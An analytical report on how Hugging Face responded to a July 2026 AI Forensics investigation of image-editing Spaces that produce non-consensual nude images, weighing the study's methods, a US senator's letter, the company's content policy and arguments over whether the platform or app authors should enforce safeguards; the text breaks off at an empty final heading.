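# Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 report on nude-image tools hosted on its platform

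## How Hugging Face hosts image-editing tools, and what AI Forensics found

Hugging Face, a company based in New York, runs the leading public website for sharing AI models. Users upload trained AI systems, datasets and small web apps, which anyone else can download or run, usually for free. Some people use the site's image-editing apps to turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, investigated this practice and published its report, *Unmoderated by Design*, on 28 July 2026. It found that most of the leading image-editing models it tried would produce such images, and that almost none of the apps it audited had a safeguard in their code. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without consent, so the report opened a dispute over whether the company or the people who publish apps on its site should enforce that rule.

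Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the usual term for nude or sexual images of a real, identifiable person, whether genuine photographs or AI fakes, that are made or shared without that person's consent. A nudify tool is software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Sexual images of minors, including AI-generated ones, are called child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

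The chip maker Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote that the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 1 million apps. In the July AI Forensics report, Paul Bouchaud and Silvia Semenzin gave a higher figure for apps, 1.5 million.

### Models, Spaces and the computers they run on

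A model is a trained AI system, stored as a file of numbers (its weights) that others can download and run. Hugging Face's *Models* describes the repositories, or project folders, that hold these files. To use a model, someone must load it onto a computer and write code to pass it a picture and an instruction. The model's developer is whoever trained it, often a company or a research group, and may not be involved in what others build with it. Users also share LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model, for example to reproduce one person's likeness.

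A Space is a small web app that lets anyone run a model in the browser. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists chatbots, image editors and translation tools as examples in its public guide, *Hugging Face*. The guide notes that most Spaces need no coding knowledge or installation, and mentions reports of users uploading models that can generate non-consensual material. The Space author is the user who writes and publishes the app. That person may not have helped train the model it runs, and works for Hugging Face only if the company made that Space.

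Authors can build a Space with Gradio, a toolkit for making AI demos in the programming language Python, or with Docker, a system for packaging arbitrary software, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces*. A Space can also be a simple static web page. The code sits in a repository, as a model does, and Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* explains that the app rebuilds and restarts whenever its author changes the code. An author can make a Space private or public, and anyone can read and copy the code of a public Space. A paid plan adds a "protected" setting, which hides the code but leaves the running app open to the public.

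A visitor to a Space uploads a photograph and types what should change. The Space author's code passes both to the model, which generates a new picture. The author can add input moderation, which checks the text or the uploaded photograph before they reach the model, and output moderation, which checks the new picture before the visitor sees it. If the author adds neither, the app displays whatever the model returns. The model itself may be less able to produce nude images, for example because its developer left them out of the training data.

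By default, this computing happens on machines that Hugging Face supplies. The basic machine has no hourly charge but lacks a graphics processor (GPU), which large image models generally need. Authors can rent GPUs, and Hugging Face's listed prices range from $0.40 an hour for a single small one to $23.50 an hour for eight. They can also apply for a grant to cover the cost.

The cheaper route is a shared pool of GPUs. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* describes it as free to all users, with daily limits on GPU time. Visitors who have not logged in get two minutes, free accounts get five and paying individuals get 40. Anyone with a verified email address and an account more than 30 days old can host two Spaces on the pool without paying, and subscribers can host ten. So when a Space on this pool edits a photograph, Hugging Face does more than store a file. It supplies the processor and, within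 the free allowance, charges nobody for the work, which matters for the argument about responsibility.

A Space can also involve another company, because it can send requests over the internet and its settings let the author store access keys to other services. The model may therefore run on that company's computers, while the Space provides the interface. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), addressed this possibility in a letter to Hugging Face on 30 July. She asked the company to explain what roles it, the Space operator, the model's developer and any third-party service each have in preventing misuse.

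### Gates and warning labels

Hugging Face gives authors two ways to put a barrier between a model and the public, and neither amounts to moderation. One is gating, which requires users to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they can reach a model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the model's author decides whether to gate it, and new models start ungated. If the author turns gating on, approval is automatic by default, so under Hugging Face's rules for authors, any user who shares a username and email address gets access at once. Authors who want to vet users individually must choose manual approval.

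Gating a model restricts access to its files, but not to Spaces that run it. A Space author who has access to the files can store an access token in the Space's settings, use it to load the model, and open the app to everyone, including people who haven't been granted access to the model themselves.

The other device is a "not-for-all-audiences" tag that contributors can add to a model's description. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, visitors then have to click through a warning before they see the page. Hugging Face staff sometimes add the tag themselves. In *Add "Not for all audiences" (NFAA, similar to NSFW) tag to model*, an employee, lunarflu, opened such a request on a user's model and described the tag as similar to "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). The warning says that the content may be sensitive, but it does not check visitors' age or purpose or change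 what the model can generate.

Labels of this kind also make things easier to find. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) reported that a simple search for demos tagged NSFW turned up Spaces for undressing people, running on Hugging Face's own hardware. They also found user-written posts on the site, which they likened to a shopping guide, that compared undressing services by price, how well each preserved the person's face, and how anatomically convincing the result was.

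### How the report's argument fits together

Bouchaud and Semenzin ran three studies. First, they had a language model read the code of popular Spaces and found hardly any safeguards. They then tested whether some of the models inside the Spaces could produce explicit pictures, since the missing safeguards would matter little if they couldn't. Finally, they set up their own Spaces to see what people would ask for, because a capability that nobody uses does limited harm.

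AI Forensics makes narrower claims than some of the coverage suggested. It takes no position against pornography or AI-generated sexual images as such. It says explicitly that it does not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools, and it draws no legal conclusions. It sent the company its findings before publication and incorporated some of the company's feedback.

The July report's weak point is that it does not show that any one public Space did all three of the following: lacked safeguards, produced nudes and received requests for them from real users. The code review covered popular Spaces across many kinds of task, the capability test covered nine models, and the record of demand came from Spaces that the researchers had built. Connecting these findings is reasonable, and a follow-up in August strengthened the inference. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and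 Faddoul, 2026) reports that an automated prototype run against live Spaces found several that would undress the person in a picture.

### The code review

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. For the Spaces that output images or video, they used GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to judge from the source code whether the author had implemented any moderation of inputs or outputs. According to the letter from the Joint Economic Committee, this review covered nearly 500 Spaces.

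Only 3% of the Spaces, which would be about 15, showed any output moderation, and none moderated prompts or uploaded images. The few that checked outputs typically used a ready-made function that comes with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. The function flags sexually explicit pictures and raises an error, and the Space then asks the user to try another idea.

Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that a language model can misread code, but they do not give an error rate. This hardly matters for the headline result, because if GLM-5.2 had missed as many moderated Spaces as it found, the moderated share would rise from 3% to 6%.

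The method's omissions are more serious. Reading a Space's code reveals only the checks its developer put there. If the app forwards requests to a commercial image service, that service may well refuse sexual prompts, but the code shows only a network call. The code also doesn't show whether the developer trained the model to draw nudity badly or not at all. Protected Spaces hide their code, so this kind of review cannot cover them, and the researchers also excluded private and gated Spaces.

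This method would also miss any filter that Hugging Face itself ran across the platform. But during the week the researchers were watching, hundreds of sexual requests reached the code in their decoy Spaces, so any such filter did not stop those requests.

The 3% is a percentage of all the popular Spaces that output images or video. Some of these presumably could not undress anyone; an app that only draws landscapes, for example, needs no nudity filter. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the other 97% are nudify tools without safeguards. The most-liked Spaces may also not be typical of the other million or so. Obscure Spaces may have even less moderation, since their creators have less of a reputation to protect, but the review contains no evidence either way.

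The 3% figure refers to authors who had put a filter in their own code. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) misreports it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy. The code review did not look at how often Hugging Face's staff take down Spaces.

### The test of nine models

The second study tested whether the tools could produce NCII and did not observe how people used them. The researchers identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking placed highest on 25 June. They gave each model one AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, so that no real person would be harmed, and one short, plain request to undress her, with no trick phrasing. Seven of the top nine models returned an undressed version.

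This is strong evidence that the capability is easy to reach. One success shows that a model can do it, and the researchers needed no skill to get one. The Next Web notes that mainstream services such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. The picture was synthetic, but there is little reason to expect a model to work differently on a real photograph.

The test is weaker evidence of how common the capability is, because it covered only nine models, all from the top of a ranking. Even if the nine had been drawn at random from all image-editing models on the site, a result of seven out of nine would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 97%. The test also doesn't show that the two models that failed to comply are safe, because the researchers made only one kind of attempt and another wording might have worked.

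Accounts of the study also differ on what the researchers tested. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they identified the models powering the Spaces and prompted "the model", and AI Forensics' project page uses the same wording. But Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* says the researchers tested the most popular Spaces. Hassan's letter, which relies on WIRED for this point, likewise says that seven of nine highly ranked Spaces undressed the woman.

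The difference matters because a Space can add a filter to a compliant model, in which case the model fails the test but the Space passes. Filters were rare in the code review, so most of the Spaces in question probably would have complied. But that is inferred from two studies, and the sentence "seven of nine Spaces undressed a woman" presents it as an observation. The researchers have also blurred this distinction. In their August note, Bouchaud and Faddoul say the July report documented how prevalent such Spaces are, although it did not measure their prevalence.

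Many Spaces can run the same model, so the seven compliant models may power far more than seven apps. This is another advantage of testing models, which press accounts leave out.

### The decoy Spaces

No dataset of real prompts from Hugging Face's users existed, so the researchers made one. They published their own image-editing Spaces (The Next Web mentions only one) and logged what visitors submitted. The Spaces generated nothing and showed every visitor a generic error message. A notice asked people not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to. The researchers did not present the Spaces as adult tools, and they recorded no accounts, IP addresses or device identifiers.

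After a week they had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, with duplicates removed. To spare the team from looking at all of it, they had Gemma 4, an open model from Google that handles both text and pictures, sort the requests, and they checked a subset by hand. Bouchaud and Semenzin published the results as percentages, several of them percentages of other percentages, which makes the sizes hard to see. Converted into approximate counts, they look like this:

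| Type of submission | Published share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions in the week | | 1,081 |
| Ordinary edits, such as restoring an old picture | the remaining 27% | 292 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
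| Sexual requests concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Recognizable people such as celebrities made up 3.6% of requests, or at most about 39. Nearly everyone else in the pictures was, or appeared to be, a member of the general public. These figures cover only the decoys. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) mistakenly attributed the 73% to the biggest Spaces on the site, whose traffic the researchers never saw. The mistake is understandable because AI Forensics' project page introduces the figure by mentioning both its investigation of the most widely used Spaces and the creation of its own.

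The July report and the August note give different figures for requests involving children. In the July report, 6.7% of the sexual requests concerned a minor, which is about 53 requests, or 4.9% of all 1,081. In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul wrote of "up to 4.5%" of cases, which is about 49 requests if they meant all submissions, or about 36 if they meant only the sexual ones. Rounding does not explain the difference, because the July percentages imply at least about 52 requests. The note does not explain the change, and the figures cannot be reconciled from what the researchers have published. Perhaps someone rechecked the doubtful cases, since both people and software find it hard to judge age from a picture, but that is a guess. By any of these counts, Spaces that nobody had advertised for sexual use received several dozen requests for sexual images of children in a week.

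The 655 prompts are an upper limit on the number of NCII requests in the sample, because the definition requires a real, identifiable person who has not consented. The researchers concede that they do not know how many of the people pictured were real rather than AI-generated, and they could not find out whether anyone had consented. They consider it highly likely that the users who sent such prompts were trying to make non-consensual images of a real person. That seems right for many of them, but nobody can say how far below 655 the true number is. This uncertainty matters less for the requests concerning minors, since an AI-generated sexual image of a child is CSAM whether or not the child exists.

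Because the researchers logged no identifiers, they could not tell whether a hundred requests came from a hundred visitors or from one. Removing duplicates eliminates exact repeats but not reworded attempts, which were likely because every request failed and people who get an error message tend to change the prompt and try again. If people making sexual requests retried more often than other visitors, the 73% overstates their share of visitors. For example, if they sent three versions each on average and everyone else sent one, about 47% of visitors made sexual requests. At ten versions each, the share would be about 21%. These multipliers are invented. Counting sessions would have made them unnecessary, but the researchers had decided, defensibly, to hold no data that could identify anyone.

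A new image editor with no following, like the decoys, does not get the same visitors as the best-known ones. Someone who wants to restore a family photograph can use ChatGPT or a top-ranked Space. Someone whose request ChatGPT and Gemini have already refused has good reason to try unfamiliar Spaces further down the list. This would make the decoys' traffic more sexual than that of the site's popular editors. But established Spaces known for undressing people may draw those users away, which would have the opposite effect. One week of traffic to a handful of Spaces is not enough to show which effect is larger.

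Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that because their decoy Spaces carried no adult branding, the 73% should count as a lower bound on the share of explicit content that such Spaces process. The argument works for Spaces that advertise themselves as nudify tools, which surely receive a higher share of sexual requests than a neutrally named editor does. It does not work for image-editing Spaces in general, because an ordinary editor carries no adult branding either, and its share could be lower than the decoys'.

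Most of the other identifiable distortions seem to raise the 73% figure. They include retries after an error and visitors whom other services had turned away. Removing duplicates may also have raised it, if many identical requests to remove a background were counted as one. The claim is also about what Spaces process, but the figure is based on what people ask for, and two of the nine models in the researchers' own test did not produce the nude. The 73% is an estimate of what a few unknown Spaces received in one week, and the share on the site's popular editors could be higher or lower.

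## What Hugging Face said and did after the report

Hugging Face is known to have made two statements in response to *Unmoderated by Design*. It acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' adoption of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Both statements appear in a letter that Senator Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent the company two days after the report's publication, in which she also asked how many tools the company had removed. General web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no published reply to her, no takedown figures, and no example of a nudify tool removed by Hugging Face after 28 July.

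Those searches did not systematically cover Hugging Face's blog, documentation, forum and changelog, where a technical change could appear without press coverage. The company could also have removed tools or answered the senator without announcing it. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face did nothing.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
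| 25 June | AI Forensics collects the Spaces for its code review |
| Between 25 June and 28 July | AI Forensics sends Hugging Face its findings |
| 28 July | AI Forensics publishes the report |
| 30 July | Hassan writes to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue |
| 5 August | AI Forensics announces a prototype that tests live Spaces |
| 20 August | Hassan's deadline for a reply |
| 3 September | Nvidia announces its agreement to buy Hugging Face |
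| 21 October | ConductAtlas makes its latest recorded capture of the content policy |

Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that they notified Hugging Face in advance so that it could act before the findings reached a wider audience. They did not say when. They collected the Spaces for the code review on 25 June, so the company had at most 33 days' warning of those results. Hugging Face evidently knew of the findings before the public did, but Bouchaud and Semenzin did not publish its feedback or mark the passages they changed because of it, so it is unclear which findings the company disputed.

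If Hugging Face removed some tools as soon as it received the findings, in the weeks before publication, a count starting on 28 July would miss those removals even though they were a response to the research. The researchers noted in a disclaimer that the platform's moderation systems may have changed since the audit. They did not report repeating the code review just before they published.

The Next Web's article of 29 July included no comment from Hugging Face. By the next morning, the French high commissioner for children had referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

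### The two statements

Hassan took both statements from a WIRED article of 28 July and introduced each with "reportedly". She quoted only the word "gap" from the company and paraphrased the rest, so the exact wording is unreliable. "Not technically possible" may be what the company said, or it may summarize a longer answer about cost, speed or accuracy.

In the Joint Economic Committee's version, Hugging Face refers to a gap in safeguard adoption "among some developers of image-editing tools". Calling this a gap is a concession, because it implies that these developers should be adopting safeguards and that some of them are not. The company could have argued instead that a general-purpose image editor needs no safeguards, or that AI Forensics had missed the ones that existed.

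"Some" looks like an understatement, though. The code review found so few filters that it doesn't support the idea that most authors had installed them. But the review covered more than photo editors, and Hugging Face may have been counting protections that the review could not detect.

The statement also does not describe the work. "Working to address the issue" could mean writing a help page that recommends a filter or refusing to host image editors that lack one. Hassan asked for a description of the work and a timeline.

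Together, the two statements leave most of the checking to Space authors. If Hugging Face cannot check prompts and pictures centrally, the people who write the apps have to do it, and the company's role is to encourage them. This overlooks several measures a host could take without reading anyone's prompts. For example, it could require a filter as a condition of publishing an image editor, or test each popular editor on a picture and take down the ones that fail. AI Forensics proposed the second measure when it announced its prototype on 5 August. On their project page, Bouchaud and Semenzin describe automatic detection of such apps as technically feasible and say that deploying it would be a substantial mitigation. The prototype examines the tools, not what users submit or generate, so even a perfect version would not contradict what Hugging Face reportedly said about prompts and outputs.

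In 2025, the AI news site Transformer asked Hugging Face about tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes the company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, as replying, "Our team is always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She added that this included content people reported directly. Her answer is compatible with the 2026 statement, but it emphasizes the staff's own search for violations, while the 2026 statement is about what outside developers build into their apps.

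### What Hassan asked

Hassan wrote as the committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. She signed the letter alone and sent copies to the chairman, David Schweikert, and the vice chairman, Eric Schmitt. She asked Hugging Face to provide information within 21 days, and the letter mentions no penalty for failing to answer.

Two of the questions were how many Spaces or other third-party tools Hugging Face had identified since publication as capable of generating NCII, and how many it had removed "or otherwise enforced against". Either figure would mean little without the other. For example, 40 removals would be a thorough response if the company had found 45 such tools but a token one if it had found 2,000.

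Even if Hugging Face gave both numbers, a small number of identified tools could mean either that few exist or that the company did not look very hard, and Hassan did not ask how it searched. "Otherwise enforced against" could cover anything from a warning to a ban, so a single total would not show how severe the measures were. The start date would exclude anything Hugging Face did between receiving the findings and 28 July. The questions are about tools, so they don't cover the user-written posts comparing undressing services.

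Other questions covered Hugging Face's practices at the time of publication. Hassan asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how the company made sure that hosted tools followed its policies, and how it identified and responded to prompts that broke them. She asked separately about any additional safeguards against NCII and against sexual content involving minors.

AI Forensics' decoy Spaces received sexual prompts, including some that concerned minors, which shows that Hugging Face had no check that reliably stopped them. The experiment can't show whether staff later reviewed any of these requests or acted against the accounts that sent them.

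Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what specific limitations had prevented it from doing so. Results from a failed attempt would be evidence that others could examine, but without an attempt, any claim that either is infeasible would be only a prediction. She also asked whether Hugging Face maintains any machine-learning or rule-based filters at all. If it does, even on one part of the site, the obstacle is more likely to be scale or cost than impossibility.

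Her last question was how people can tell Hugging Face that someone used a hosted tool to make intimate images of them. eSafety's guide links to a company page for reporting content that violates its policies. That page can work for someone who has found an offending Space. It is much less useful to a person who has been sent a fake nude of herself, because she usually can't tell from the picture alone which app produced it or whether the app was on Hugging Face. She would need a way to report the harm without identifying the tool, and the company would need a way to trace the tool.

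Hassan's office publicized the request in a Joint Economic Committee press release, *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*, which links to the letter but not to a reply. On 6 December, 108 days after the deadline, the searches still found no reply. Hassan had asked Hugging Face to send its correspondence to the committee, so the company may have replied privately.

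### Removals and account bans

If someone documented a removal after July, it would be hard to credit to AI Forensics alone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* had drawn attention to the problem on 25 June, a month before the nonprofit published its report. Hassan's letter and the French referral added political pressure. Bouchaud and Semenzin expected an EU ban on nudifier apps to take effect on 2 December, which would also give Hugging Face a legal reason to act.

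The sale to Nvidia also makes it harder to tell whether the July report prompted a particular removal, since a company being acquired has its own reasons to avoid scandal. Huang wrote that Hugging Face would remain an open platform, and *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported that developers would not have to use Nvidia's hardware. Neither commitment settles how strictly the site will moderate image tools. A statement from Hugging Face, or a close match between the removed Spaces and those AI Forensics had examined, would help tie a removal to the report.

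ConductAtlas' 22 August capture of Hugging Face's content policy lists "Removing or Disabling access to the Content" among the enforcement actions, along with suspending or terminating accounts. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the company took down a model marketed for cyberattacks in early October and did not respond when asked why it had left others up.

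For nudify tools, the closest thing to evidence is AI Forensics' August follow-up, in which the prototype found live Spaces that would still undress a person in a picture. The word "follow-up" suggests that the researchers ran it after 28 July. If they did, Hugging Face had not removed every such Space within about a week of publication. That is a short time, and the result does not cover the months since.

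Checking whether particular Spaces are still online also would not show whether Hugging Face had acted. A Space can disappear because Hugging Face removed it, because its author deleted it, or because its author made it private after reading the news. A before-and-after count of nudify Spaces would measure availability, which matters most to potential victims, but would not show who was responsible for the change.

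Account bans are even harder for outsiders to observe, and the December searches found no reported case connected with the July findings. The company might ban people who publish nudify Spaces or visitors who use them. AI Forensics could help identify the publishers by naming Spaces, but not the visitors, because it kept no record of who used its decoys. Anyone who loses an account or a Space can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, but such complaints need not become public.

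### The content policy before and after 28 July

Hugging Face already prohibited non-consensual sexual content when AI Forensics began its work. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* records the policy as of 11 May 2026, under which restricted content may include sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", and "Underage nudity or any sexual Content involving minors".

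Hassan's staff consulted the policy on 29 July, the day after publication. The Joint Economic Committee quotes the phrases "without explicit consent" and "any sexual [c]ontent involving minors", which match the May text, so the company had not changed them in response to the advance notice.

The evidence for the following months is indirect. ConductAtlas captured the policy on 22 August and as late as 21 October, and recorded no change since its first capture. Its summary of the August version still describes an outright ban on sexual material involving minors, but its public record of that version does not reproduce the clause on consent. The policy was dated 10 April 2025. If Hugging Face updates that date whenever it revises the text, the wording is more than a year older than the July report.

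ConductAtlas stated on its May page that Hugging Face had changed the document before, which seems to conflict with its later statement that no change had been recorded. The May statement appears in an advertisement for the site's alerts, so it may be boilerplate, or ConductAtlas may have restarted its records in between. The two captures also have different digital fingerprints (strings computed from a file, which change if the file does). However, ConductAtlas computed the August fingerprint from extracted text and does not specify what it used for the May one, so the mismatch may reflect a change of method. The clauses on consent and minors most likely stayed the same through 21 October. A rewording between 29 July and 22 August is possible, and these captures cannot rule out one after 21 October.

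Hugging Face could change its enforcement without changing its policy, because the existing text gives it broad discretion. In another clause that ConductAtlas preserved in May, the company reserves the right to moderate other types of content as machine learning advances, and describes consent as "a core value" in doing so. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the content policy is meant to address consent both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented, and the second clearly covers fake nudes of real people.

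Still, the company could have cleared up an ambiguity in its policy. The clause on consent most naturally describes a picture rather than the tool that made it. A Space that advertises undressing strangers is an easy case, since its whole purpose is to make the prohibited pictures. But many of the tools at issue are general editors that will restore an old photograph or undress a classmate, depending on the visitor's request. The policy's wording leaves unclear whether someone who hosts such an editor without a filter breaks the rules, or only the visitor who makes the picture.

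Another clause in the policy requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas describes this as a duty on users in general, although its label for the clause refers to Australian users. The clause does not mention intimate images of adults. Adding them would have been an obvious amendment after the July report, and would have given the rules a basis for addressing the "gap" in safeguard adoption. ConductAtlas recorded no such amendment between its August and October captures.

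### Gating, default filters and search

The remaining measures would change how the site works. None came up in the December searches, so there is nothing yet to attribute to the July report, though the searches were too general to rule out a minor technical change.

Hugging Face could have required gating for image models that produce nudes, instead of leaving the choice to each model's author. But gating a model does not restrict the Spaces that run it, so this would have done little about the free browser apps that most concerned AI Forensics.

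A default safety filter would better fit Hugging Face's own account of the problem. If too few authors adopt safeguards, the company could supply image-editing Spaces with a filter already on, which authors would have to remove deliberately. Each app would do its own checking, so Hugging Face would not need to scan the whole platform. The filter would probably cover apps whose authors never thought about moderation, but it would not stop an author who wants to offer undressing.

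ConductAtlas captured Hugging Face's rule on the "not-for-all-audiences" label on 9 July, 19 days before the report came out, so the label can't be a response to it. Applying the label more widely would show the warning to more visitors, but it would also make nudify Spaces easier to search for, unless Hugging Face kept tagged image editors out of search results and rankings.

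## Who should prevent the images: the platform or the author of each tool

Hugging Face described the problem as a gap in developers' safeguards and reportedly said that it could not filter the whole platform, which left the job of preventing NCII mainly to Space authors. AI Forensics wants the company to do more of it. Hugging Face has not published a full defense of its position. Its public policy page lists about three dozen submissions, statements and guides, and describes the company's approach as "responsible openness". None of the titles mentions intimate images, and the newest item dates from March 2026, four months before the AI Forensics report. Most of the arguments for leaving safeguards to authors therefore come from other people, and the company may not agree with all of them.

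### The case for leaving it to authors

Open-source advocates argue that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for undressing people, according to The Next Web, which does not name the advocates. They say a rule that held infrastructure companies responsible for what their users do would also put GitHub, the best-known site for sharing software code, and every cloud provider at fault. They would put the safeguard in the model and in the law.

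Hugging Face differs from commercial nudify sites. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes sites that show visitors non-consensual nudes on arrival, including one marketed to people too shy to talk to someone they love. The operators of those sites chose to offer tools for making such images and advertise them for that use, whereas Hugging Face provides general hosting and its users decide what to upload.

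Many of the tools are also general image editors with plenty of lawful uses. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how sites like Hugging Face police uploads, Gorwa and Veale (2024) treat models as tools whose uses even their creators cannot fully foresee. They say a moderator could judge a model by what its author intended, by what people have actually done with it, or by what it could do. These tests resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault). Intent is the easiest to judge because a title and description often reveal it, but a general editor would pass that test even if it will also undress people. To judge a model by its actual or possible uses, a host has to monitor how people use it elsewhere or predict misuse, which takes staff and expertise.

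The author presumably knows the tool best, and Hugging Face relies on that knowledge in practice. Its post about safeguards mentions audience tags, model cards that set out a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, and Open Responsible AI Licenses, which let a developer attach conditions to a model's use. Gorwa and Veale explain that such a license ends if, for example, the user makes realistic images of people without declaring them synthetic. Hugging Face's policy lets it restrict content that breaches a license, so the company can help enforce the developer's conditions. This is the closest the company's own writing comes to arguing that authors are responsible.

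A license only binds someone who has accepted it, and a visitor who opens a Space to edit a photograph may never see the license of the model inside. An author who knows a tool well may also not want to restrict it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes uploaders who gave such models generic names, apparently to hide their purpose.

Another argument is that adult content can be consensual. In *Position*, a paper on how AI research neglects this kind of abuse, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that consent, not whether an image is synthetic, separates harmful sexual images from safe ones. They count AI-generated artistic nudity made as self-expression as safe, and warn that tools for detecting synthetic images could censor legitimate work. They also note that abuse need not involve full nudity, since people have used AI to remove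 women's hijabs. In an interview published by Lawfare, a law and national security site, the interviewer likewise distinguished a nude that someone chose to upload from a suggestive picture of a clothed person who never agreed to it.

Free-speech critics have made a related complaint about legislation. Masnick and Moody's *nudification*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, includes Masnick's criticism of a Minnesota law against nudify tools. Masnick accepts that the state may have a legitimate interest in stopping non-consensual images, but objects that the law covers pictures of the inner thigh and applies even to consensual images.

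These are good reasons to write any rule narrowly, but weaker reasons to prefer authors as its enforcers, because neither a Space author nor Hugging Face can tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed. A nudity filter blocks the same consensual pictures whoever installs it. Authors can offer variety, though. One could block all nudity while another ran an editor for adults who had proved they were editing their own pictures, whereas a single platform filter would impose one choice on everybody.

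The worry about one company deciding for everybody is also part of the wider case for open hosting. Huang argues that openly available models help spread leadership in AI across companies, institutions and communities, and let universities and startups build on advanced systems without training every model from scratch. This argument is about AI in general, so applying it to a filter for nude images is an extrapolation. Still, Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, and the sale to Nvidia makes the worry more serious. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reports that Nvidia has released more than 500 models on the site and calls itself the largest contributor of open models there. A company that moderates its competitors' models while publishing its own has a conflict of interest. Someone who accepts a central filter for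 nude images might reasonably worry about what else the same company would filter.

No host can recall a model once someone has downloaded it. Whatever Hugging Face changes on its website, that person can still run the model at home, remove any filter that came with it and pass it on. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of tools for making fake images of identifiable people, credits the community that develops open models with widening access to image generation.

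### The case for making the platform act

Bouchaud and Semenzin describe their goal as better moderation. They base their case on what Hugging Face contributes and what it could prevent. They do not call the company the source of the images or object to pornography as such.

The letter from the Joint Economic Committee quotes a lead AI Forensics researcher, who said that lacking "the means or will to moderate" such tools should not exempt Hugging Face from responsibility for their deployment and "predictable outcomes". This standard is demanding because it covers companies that are unable to moderate as well as those that are unwilling. It seems to imply that a company should not run an app it cannot moderate.

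The outcomes were predictable. In September 2025 a user of Hugging Face's own forum posted *Urgent Community Concern*, a warning that people could use Spaces to make explicit pictures from photographs of innocent people. The post does not show that staff read it, but according to Transformer, senior leaders had called non-consensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in a 2024 article for Teen Vogue, and the company removed some tools for making it after press investigations in 2025. So Hugging Face knew about the harm and knew that people had used its site to distribute such tools, though this is not the same as knowing that people were using a particular Space to undress others.

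Besides storing the tools, Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own machines by default and decides the order in which visitors see them. AI Forensics took the models it tested from the top of that ranking, so a visitor looking for an ordinary image editor would have found the same Spaces. Nothing the researchers published suggests that the company promoted these Spaces because they could undress people. Bouchaud and Semenzin say on their project page that Hugging Face is "helping users compare, benchmark and optimize" such tools. This seems overstated, because users wrote the comparisons and the company hosted them.

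Hugging Face already prohibits sexual content made without consent, so its critics are asking it to apply its own rule. ConductAtlas notes that the company's policy also lets it restrict other uploads case by case. This weakens the objection about concentrated power, because the company already has that power and the dispute is over whether it should use it on nudify Spaces.

GitHub's example, which advocates cite, supports removing purpose-built nudify tools much more clearly than it supports requiring a filter in every editor. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects that are designed for making NCII with AI, or that encourage, support or even suggest it. GitHub says it judges each project in context, including how it is configured and marketed. A code repository can evidently accept some responsibility for the tools it hosts and remain a repository. However, the rule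 is mainly about what a project is for or promotes, so a general editor with an innocent description might well comply.

The best argument for platform responsibility is that Hugging Face sets the terms for every author and is the only party that can act on all Spaces at once. Each author controls only their own Spaces, and the code review found that few had added a filter. Some authors may not know that the model they use can produce nudes, and others want it to. Hassan's letter cites two legal scholars, Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that those who control AI infrastructure are well placed to limit malicious use and should take reasonable steps once they learn of it. Lack of money and expertise should also become less of an obstacle under Nvidia, which says it could help improve the site's safety and model evaluation, according to Xinhua.

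### Storing a model and running a Space

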